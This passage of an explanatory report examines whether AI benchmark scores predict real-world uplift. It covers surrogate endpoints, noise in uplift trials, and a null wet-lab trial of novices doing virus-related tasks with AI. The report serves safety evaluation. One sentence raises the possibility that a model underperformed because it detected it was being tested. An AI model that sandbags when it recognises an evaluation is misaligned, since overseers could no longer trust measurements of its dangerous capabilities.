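In each trial the treatment acts entirely through the marker, so the marker can meet Prentice's criterion every time. But the relationship between marker and outcome differs between trials, so someone who knows only that a new treatment raised the marker by 20 points can't tell whether it will help or harm.

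An example of the opposite case is a hypothetical drug that lowers fever and kills bacteria by separate routes, both in proportion to the dose. Across trials of different doses, larger falls in temperature go with more cures, and R² is close to 1. But within any one trial, a patient on the drug is more likely to recover than a placebo patient with the same temperature, so temperature fails Prentice's test. Temperature is still a good guide to how well this drug works at a new dose, though it would be a poor guide to a drug that only lowers fever.

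A benchmark could be useful in the way that temperature is here. If models with higher scores reliably help people more, the scores can predict helpfulness even if answering exam questions isn't what makes a model helpful. But a new kind of model may break the pattern.

### Treating each change to an AI system as a trial

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats each change to a commercial AI system, such as rewritten instructions or a new underlying model, as one trial. A company can measure how the change affects an automated score. It can also randomly give some customers the new version and measure how the change affects what customers do. His main example is a customer support assistant. The score is the share of replies that resolve the question, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays resolved for a week without help from a human.

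Both measurements contain noise, which makes a good benchmark look worse than it is. The size of the distortion depends on the reliability of each measurement, which is the share of the variation that is real:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

observed R² = reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcomes × true R²

In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The true effects on customers have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and may discard a benchmark that predicts fairly well.

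Subtracting the known noise from the variances corrects the estimated R² on average, but individual estimates can still be wrong. Schultzberg simulated datasets of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation on both sides. The uncorrected estimates were too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected ones were too high by 0.03 on average, but a typical estimate still missed by about 0.17. Uplift trials usually have few participants, so their results are noisy, and a weak correlation with benchmark scores does not prove that the scores are useless.

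Schultzberg also calculates the surrogate threshold effect for the support assistant. The average change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of resolved problems by 0.05 points. Each further point on the score adds about 0.09 points to the predicted increase in that share. A change that raises the score by 2.94 points therefore has a predicted benefit of about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10% chance that it does nothing or makes things worse. If the company accepts that risk, it can release changes that raise the score by more than 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by more than 3.02, without testing them on customers. Only about 14% of changes qualify for release and 6% for dropping, so even with an R² of 0.6, the company would have to test the other 80% on customers.

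Benchmark scores can be biased as well as noisy, because many benchmarks use another AI model to grade the answers. If the grader is slightly worse at recognising correct answers from the new version, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar, adding more questions won't remove the bias. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a grader that is three percentage points less likely to recognise the new version's correct answers makes a true gain of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25.

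### How a mixed dataset can create a false correlation

The changes in a dataset also have to be of the same kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes, and within each group the score doesn't predict the outcome (R² is 0). But changes in one group have both higher scores and better outcomes than changes in the other, so R² is 0.81 when he combines the groups. A company could conclude from the combined result that the benchmark works, although it wouldn't help choose between two changes of the same kind.

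Schultzberg considers comparisons between whole models the extreme case of this mistake. A model from 2026 will usually score higher than one from 2023 and be more useful to people, so almost any benchmark will correlate with uplift across those years. That correlation doesn't mean a five-point difference between two current models matters. Adjudicators usually have to judge a model that is slightly better than the previous one, and the correlation across generations is least informative for that comparison.

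### The test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried his method on public data from 183 tests in which the website Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many readers clicked.

The ratings barely predicted the clicks, with an R² of 0.023 after correction for noise. Noise can't explain the result, because reliability was high for both measures (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks). Ratings would have to differ by 134 points to be trusted, but the scale allows a maximum difference of 100, so no headline could qualify.

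This result is weak evidence about benchmarks in general, because Schultzberg deliberately used a rating of clarity to predict clicks, and a clear headline may leave readers with no reason to click. But the test shows that the method can reject a precise score that measures the wrong thing.

A score designed for the outcome did better on the same archive. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict clicks directly. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. The researchers then used past experiments to learn how predictions translate into clicks. A straight-line adjustment still missed by 3.8 standard errors, but more flexible methods came within the margin of error. The researchers had thousands of experiments of a single type to learn from, and they warn that nobody can verify the relationship for a new kind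 of treatment.

### Predicting harmful uplift from benchmark scores

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes doing something similar for dangerous abilities. Researchers would collect past uplift trials and fit an equation:

U = β₁ × B₁ + β₂ × B₂ + … + βₙ × Bₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each B is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits the past results. A developer could put a new model's scores into the equation and predict its uplift within hours. It would run a trial with people only as a spot check, or when the prediction passed a set level. Each danger would have its own equation. For example, biology exams might predict biological uplift, and hacking exercises might predict uplift in cyberattacks.

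The proposal doesn't estimate how many past trials the equation would need. Under a standard calculation for correlations, an R² of 0.6 from nine pairs of results has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.90, so the benchmark could be a nearly useless predictor or an excellent one. With 100 pairs, the interval narrows to about 0.47 to 0.71. These figures assume a single benchmark and no measurement noise, and each additional benchmark in the equation requires more data.

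Schultzberg's simulations also suggest using hundreds of paired results. He set a true R² of 0.6 and aimed for a rule under which at most 5% of the changes released without testing would be useless or harmful. With 100 past results, 20% of the simulated datasets produced a rule that broke this limit, compared with 13% with 200 results and 6% with 400. About 100 paired results therefore looks like a minimum, and several hundred would be much safer.

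The public record is far smaller. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Five of them reported uplift ratios, and because some tested several models, there are nine ratios in all, from 0.94 to 2.5. These ratios cover four tasks, and most come from one company, Anthropic. Repeated measurements also vary a good deal. When Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people draft plans for acquiring bioweapons, the ratio was 2.1 in one evaluation and 1.5 in a later one.

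Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set models' approximate scores on the Virology Capabilities Test beside what developers reported about biological uplift. Four of the seven models are enough to show the problem:

| Model | Virology score | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | No ratio; slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors |
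| GPT-5.5 | 52% | No ratio; "modest" |

Only Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 have both a benchmark score and an uplift ratio, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. That line rises by 0.05 in uplift per benchmark point. It would predict a ratio of about 2.2 for Opus 4.6, above the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance, but Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor.

This doesn't prove that the virology score is a bad predictor. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the differences between the Claude models may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. But these data are not good enough to fit the proposed equation responsibly.

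### Medical advice

A few studies outside dangerous abilities report both how well a model does alone and how well people do with it. In the medical advice trial described earlier, which Bean and colleagues ran and Raman and colleagues reanalysed, participants had to name a condition and decide what to do about it, for example care for themselves or go to hospital. On naming the condition, the models scored 95% alone and participants using them scored 34%. On deciding what to do, the scores were 56% and 44%. On both tasks, participants using a model did no better than people without one.

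The models' own scores suggested that they would be far more useful for diagnosis than for deciding what to do, but real users did worse on diagnosis than on deciding what to do. The tasks have different numbers of possible answers, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the benchmark was a poor predictor of even which task the models would help with most.

### Software developers

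METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has run the best-known trials of AI in programming. These trials matter for safety because some developers set a capability threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research.

3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a profile on a mathematics education site, describes the trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38 to 39%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

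METR also publishes a benchmark that measures how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. AI Engineer summarises a talk in which METR's Joel Becker contrasted the rapid progress on that benchmark with the trial, and concluded that the two kinds of measurement can give surprisingly different results. One reason is that work can pass a test without being acceptable. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI systems that passed the automated checks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

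One trial's result is also an uncertain guide to the next. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much repeat trials might differ if AI's effect varied between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The results could range from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time taken by 18% among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% among new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall saving of about 6%, and a saving of between 5% and 25% depending on the task and the developer.

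METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

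If this problem gets worse as models improve, trials will miss more of the benefit while benchmark scores keep rising, and the benchmark will seem to lose its predictive power. Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's own impressions. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median worker reported that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. The developers in the 2025 trial had also expected a large benefit but worked more slowly with AI.

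A newer design gives every participant AI and varies the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part. Researchers can also compare the difference in outcomes directly with the difference in the two models' benchmark scores, as trial-level surrogacy requires. But most capability thresholds concern how much a model helps compared with no AI at all, which this design can't measure. The study was also a pilot with a single task.

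### Novices on biology tasks at a computer

The closest evidence on dangerous abilities comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based study described earlier. Over two months, ten people without a science background answered written questions, switching from task to task between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with a technical background worked under one of these two conditions, and most did a single long programming task. The tasks came from eight existing benchmarks, and participants could use several leading models together.

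The models often did better alone than novices did using them. Strong models did help novices, as the benchmark scores suggested, but the scores overstated how much of the models' ability novices could use. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but the comparison favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

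This study can't validate the benchmarks, however, because it used benchmark questions as the outcome. It tests whether a person with a model can correctly answer the questions that the model gets right alone, not whether those answers predict success at anything else. Given Hong and colleagues' null result in the laboratory, the evidence supports a link from a model's score to a novice's written answers, but not yet from written answers to physical work.

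### Whether any benchmark of dangerous ability is valid

No benchmark of dangerous ability has yet passed a test of trial-level surrogacy, and none has enough paired benchmark and trial results for anyone to run one properly. Some reviews nevertheless describe benchmarks as "validated". Anterola and colleagues count the Virology Capabilities Test as validated because specialist organisations created it and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it, which shows that experts respect the questions but not that a higher score means more uplift.

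Even by their looser standard, Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that was widely accepted, still hard enough to separate the best models, and relevant to every stage of an attack. They link the virology test mainly to one stage out of six. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

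If AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 40% to 80% while the chance at another stays at 1%, the overall chance remains below 1%. The score on a benchmark that covers the stage AI improves could therefore double while the danger stayed low. Anterola and colleagues caution that the danger may not stay low, because specialised design software and automated laboratories are weakening the physical barriers.

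Cybersecurity has a better test, in which an AI model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from the first break-in to control of the system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Because the test covers the whole attack, interpreting its results takes fewer assumptions than interpreting scores on exam questions. But a simulated network differs from a real one with people defending it, and the test measures only what the model can do on its own. The only cyber uplift study listed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* tested 62 volunteers at Meta with a much older model. It found no significant effect and reported no ratio.

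Anterola and colleagues propose filling the gap in biology with expert judgement. Panels would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates and their uncertainty. This would make the assumptions explicit, but experts have predicted uplift poorly. The developers and outside experts in METR's 2025 trial got the direction of the effect wrong, and the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial surprised most specialists and experienced forecasters.

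### A proposal for regular trials

Luca Righetti, who helped run that laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR that researchers should run large randomised trials about twice a year. Developers would keep using benchmarks to test each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. He accepts that a trial before every release is impractical, because four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was under way.

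Righetti considers the cost of trials manageable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Models soon outgrow benchmarks, so developers have to keep paying for new ones. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap. The main obstacle is finding people who can run such studies. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, though he expects later ones to be quicker.

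At two trials a year, researchers would need many years to collect enough data for the regression that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes. If each trial tested four models, they would collect eight paired results a year and take more than 12 years to reach 100. Models in the same trial would also share a comparison group, so their results would not be fully independent. Trials of different dangers would divide the data further, since uplift in growing cells may be a poor predictor of uplift in hacking.

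Regular trials could still show much sooner that a benchmark is misleading. If virology scores rose by 20 points over two years and a series of large trials found no change in what novices could do, an adjudicator would have good reason to give the scores less weight. If uplift rose along with the scores, the next high score would deserve more attention. Righetti also recommends that researchers publish forecasts before each trial, so that everyone can see how much the result should change their minds.

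If researchers ran trials only on high-scoring models, they would not find out whether low-scoring models also help people do harm. Schultzberg suggests that companies test a random sample of the changes that the automated score would have let through. Regulators could similarly include a few low-scoring models in each trial.

Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can reverse. If a developer offers a model through its own service and a trial later finds uplift, the developer can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a developer can't take back a model's weights (the files needed to run it) after publishing them, so the trial would have to come before the release.

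## Checking whether a null trial could have found the danger

Trials twice a year are still only a proposal, so an adjudicator who wants to know today what novices can do in a laboratory with AI has to rely mainly on one trial, which had a null result. How much that result should count depends on whether the trial would have detected a dangerous amount of help if the models had given it.

### The laboratory trial

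Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science, but few had done much laboratory work. On a 30-point scale of hands-on experience, 84% scored 10 or below. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters.

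Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators told them what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

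The main outcome, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it did so. The percentages below for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
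|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

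Only the cell task came close to a statistically significant difference (P = 0.059).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates the probability of each effect size from the data and some mild starting assumptions. The model estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped was 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

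The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.) These counts overstate the evidence, because anyone who gets past an early step that stops others is counted again at every later step they reach, so a single early advantage can put one group ahead for most of a task. A statistical model that allowed for this by using the furthest step each person reached gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

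### What forecasters had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report forecasts that 77 people made before they knew the results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecast for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups.

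| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | AI figure divided by internet figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most of the forecasters expected far too many people to finish. With four successes among 77 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group runs from about 2% to 13%, so the trial contradicts the forecasts of 16%, 27% and 40%. The ratios in the last column all lie inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is much weaker evidence against them. The forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for a novice, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

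Parry and colleagues had asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The trial's power suggests that this mild response to a surprising result was reasonable.

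### Six checks on a null result

An adjudicator can put the same questions to any null trial:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Power | How large an effect would the trial probably have detected, given how many people succeeded without AI? |
| Users | Do the participants resemble the people the threshold describes? |
| Elicitation | Did participants get as much out of the models as a determined user would? |
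| Time | Could participants have finished before the trial ended? |
| Endpoint | Is the outcome close to the danger, and common enough to reveal a difference? |
| Models | Are the models in the trial still the ones in dispute? |

Published summaries often omit the answers to these six questions. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a reader of a developer's model card may not be able to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took an exam or planned a project. An adjudicator who can't answer one of the questions from the submitted documents should ask the developer and give the null result little weight until the developer answers.

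### Power

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish all three core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that size. Their pilot work had suggested that AI would help most with assembling DNA, raising the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%. In the trial, fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at that task, so hardly anyone completed all three.

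Their later power calculation uses the odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so the internet group's 6.6% success rate corresponds to odds of about 0.07. Doubling those odds gives a success rate of roughly 12%, and tripling them gives 17.5%. The trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling and 73% power to detect a tripling. It was designed to detect a gap between 18.8% and 40.4%, which is an odds ratio of 2.9, so the low completion rates cut the power to detect much the same relative effect from 90% to a little over 70%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

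The superforecasters' median prediction, 8% against 16%, is slightly more than a doubling of the odds. Even if they had been exactly right about AI's effect, the trial would more likely than not have had a null result.

As in the Makena case, the confidence interval is a safer guide than a power calculation made after the trial. The interval here includes the possibility that AI made success up to 2.6 times as likely. Anthropic has used a twofold gain as a warning level, and one proposal treats a fivefold gain as cause for concern. The trial rules out a fivefold gain for these novices and these models, but not a twofold one.

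### Turning the null result into a probability

An adjudicator can work out roughly how far a null result should move an opinion. Suppose that before the trial she thought there was an even chance that AI tripled novices' odds of success, and that otherwise it made no difference. Hong and colleagues used a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so if AI does nothing, the result is non-significant 95% of the time. If AI triples the odds, the result is non-significant 27% of the time, which is 100% minus the power of 73%. Bayes' rule then gives

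P(effect | null) = (0.5 × 0.27) ÷ (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.22

Her probability falls from 50% to about 22% for a tripling. For a doubling, the 0.27 becomes 0.64 and her probability falls only to about 40%, so the trial has hardly changed her mind. Someone who started out 80% sure would end at about 53% for a tripling and 73% for a doubling.

This simplification treats every non-significant result alike, whether the AI group did slightly better, the same or worse. In fact the AI group did marginally worse. Among nine finishers, a split of four with AI and five without would occur about 25% of the time if AI did nothing, 11% of the time if it doubled the odds and 4% if it tripled them. Using those figures moves the adjudicator further:

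| Effect she had in mind | Belief before the trial | After "not significant" | After the actual split of finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds doubled | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Odds tripled | 50% | 22% | 14% |
| Odds doubled | 80% | 73% | 63% |
| Odds tripled | 80% | 53% | 39% |

The last column also has omissions, most of which would shift it in the opposite direction. It excludes results on individual tasks and intermediate steps, where the AI group was usually ahead. It considers only two possibilities, no effect or one particular effect, although AI might have raised the odds by half or set novices back. Most importantly, the calculation is for mid-2025 models used by these participants, so it is only a starting point for an adjudicator ruling on other users or a newer model.

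### Users

Limiting participants to two weeks' laboratory experience suits a threshold written for novices, but the 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, against a population average of 100. A score one standard deviation higher went with 1.9 times the odds of success at growing cells, while access to AI went with about 1.8 times the odds. The average result for 77 people is therefore a poor guide to what the most able novices could achieve with a model.

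The investigators compared participants by reasoning score, laboratory experience and previous use of AI, and found no group that AI helped more than others. They could do this only for the cell task, because too few people succeeded at the others. A trial that struggles to detect an overall effect is even worse at detecting differences between subgroups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing subgroups in advance and calculating power for those comparisons separately. Without those steps, a finding that no subgroup benefited needs the same six checks as any other null result.

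Motivation is harder to assess. Paskov and colleagues point out that misuse researchers can't recruit the people they are worried about, so they use stand-ins with different motives. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. A committed attacker might persist longer, or might lack the discipline of people who turned up to a laboratory five days a week.

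The trial provides no evidence about trained users. One commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the trial, proposed recruiting groups of PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. Righetti, in his post for METR, thinks studies of expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define, but he wants researchers to start piloting them now.

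### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort and skill people use to get a model to show its full ability. A developer's engineers can carefully write and refine instructions for a benchmark, but elicitation in the laboratory trial depended on each novice. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure text).

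An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone completely new to AI would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The trial's data give this limited support. Participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, and those who had used AI more before the trial did not gain more from it, though both comparisons were imprecise.

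*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* showed that novices can get good answers from a model when the task is a written question. In a laboratory, they also have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise when the model's answer is mistaken. Hong and colleagues suggest that many could not recognise mistaken answers. If so, a model that makes fewer mistakes would help novices more, even if they were no better at using it.

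### What the transcripts showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They wanted to know whether novices had failed because they lacked practical skill or because the models had misled them.

They began with a part of the DNA task that needs no practical skill, in which participants had to choose the right components from a set the investigators supplied and pick a suitable method of joining them. A language model ought to be most useful here, because all of this can be done at a computer. The original study recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, so it looked as though nearly everyone had the right plan and most then failed at the bench.

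Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them correct. They checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong combination, and four more had the right components but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding.

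The true effect of bad plans is probably smaller than the new figure suggests. People who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway. In the best case, if all 60 people with AI had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12, compared with 14 in the internet group. That would have been a visible benefit on this task, though most of the AI group would still have failed.

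SecureBio writes virology benchmarks, so it has some interest in people believing that high scores matter. But the recoding is based on what participants wrote in their notebooks, which leaves little room for that interest to affect the count.

Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave wrong advice on this task, and that the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the correct ones. They nonetheless attributed much of the null result to tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggested that people learn laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text.

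The results across tasks are hard to explain by a lack of tacit knowledge alone. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, so the investigators had expected novices to find it hard. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the core task with the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. There was no sign that AI raised completion of DNA assembly, where much of the work is done on a computer. Bad advice from the models would easily explain this pattern.

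Practical skill still mattered. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 failed, and fewer than one in five people in either group produced the virus. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Professionals have less to learn at the bench than novices do, so this is only indirect evidence about novices. The reanalysis makes it more likely that weak models explain part of the null result, but it doesn't show that better models would remove the practical difficulties.

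### Time allowed

Participants had 156 hours of laboratory time and were not allowed to study the tasks between sessions. An attacker would face no such limits. The time limit also affected the core tasks unevenly, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could start producing the virus. Half of the AI group had grown cells successfully by day 31 of the 58-day trial, and half of the internet group by day 45. Many people therefore had only a week or two left to produce the virus.

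A longer trial could have changed the result in either direction. The AI group was ahead at most steps when the trial ended, so more time might have turned that lead into more completions. But part of AI's benefit was speed, so the internet group might have caught up. If the threshold is about what a novice can eventually do, an adjudicator should want a longer trial. If it is about whether someone could act before the authorities noticed, the time taken is itself an outcome, and the AI group was faster at growing cells.

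Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how success in an eight-week trial relates to success over several months at making an influenza virus from start to finish. Most thought the two were strongly correlated. But the same forecasters had misjudged how many novices would finish, and no study has tested the relationship.

### Endpoint

Completing all three core tasks is the outcome closest to the danger, because someone who fails any of them has no virus. Only nine of 153 people completed all three, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can swing a result based on so few. Single tasks and intermediate steps give more data, but someone who gets halfway through a task has not produced anything.

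Small gains on single tasks can also compound. If AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, they would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). The laboratory trial showed a smaller gain, with an estimate of 1.32 for the whole sequence and no improvement in completion of the DNA task. Still, an adjudicator who reads that AI gave "a modest benefit" on each task should not assume that the benefit over a whole project would be modest too.

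The adjudicator should also check whether anyone changed the outcome during the study. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success at virus production after the last session, because they had supplied too little material for the original standard to be realistic. They did this before they knew which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen the change to favour one side. Their pooled analysis is less protected against this kind of bias, because they decided on it after seeing how few people had finished. It suggests the likely direction of the effect but can't replace the registered outcome.

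The results of Makena's null trial did not lean towards a benefit, which weakened the complaint that it had too little power. In the laboratory trial, the main outcome leaned slightly against AI but most of the others leaned in its favour, so the complaint is more reasonable there.

### Whether the models are still the ones in dispute

The participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models.

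Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. They also found that the mid-2025 models did much worse with badly written prompts, which novices tend to write. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. This evidence is closer to a benchmark than to a trial because it is about the quality of the models' advice, and whether better advice leads to better laboratory work is what is in dispute. But it is more relevant than an exam score because it concerns questions that novices actually asked, at a step where many of them went wrong.

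Other recent evidence has the same limitation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas. A novice who can't tell why an experiment failed needs this kind of help, but no novices took part. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, but it still relies on the 153-person trial for evidence of what novices can do in a laboratory. No newer randomised trial of that kind appears to be public as of early December 2026.

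An old null result doesn't become worthless, but it applies in only one direction. If novices gain nothing from a strong model, they will probably gain nothing from a weaker one. The reverse does not follow. Take the adjudicator who began with an even chance that AI tripled novices' odds and ended at 22%. That figure is for the mid-2025 models. To apply it to a model released in late 2026, she has to add the chance that progress since then has created an effect where there was none. If she puts that chance at 36%, her estimate returns to where it started:

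0.22 + (0.78 × 0.36) = 0.50

Even if she thinks it rather unlikely that the newer model has made the difference, the trial no longer moves her estimate from 50%. If she gives the newer model only a 10% chance of having made the difference, her estimate stays at about 30%, so the old trial still lowers it by most of the original amount.

The forecasters expected slow change. After seeing the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues add that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so the predictions for a repeat may be too low. The forecasters also made these predictions without the transcript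 analysis.

Righetti considers the trial informative partly because it helped to establish how well novices do at this work, which had been disputed. Future investigators can use the internet group's 6.6% to plan a trial of the right size, though the figure will become outdated as ordinary search engines and websites build in AI. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that shifting comparison groups create a "boiling frog" problem. If the comparison group improves along with the AI group, the measured uplift stays small while novices in both groups become more dangerous. An adjudicator should therefore ask for each group's success rate as well as the ratio between the two, and compare the rates with those from earlier trials.

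## Ruling when benchmarks are high and the trial is null

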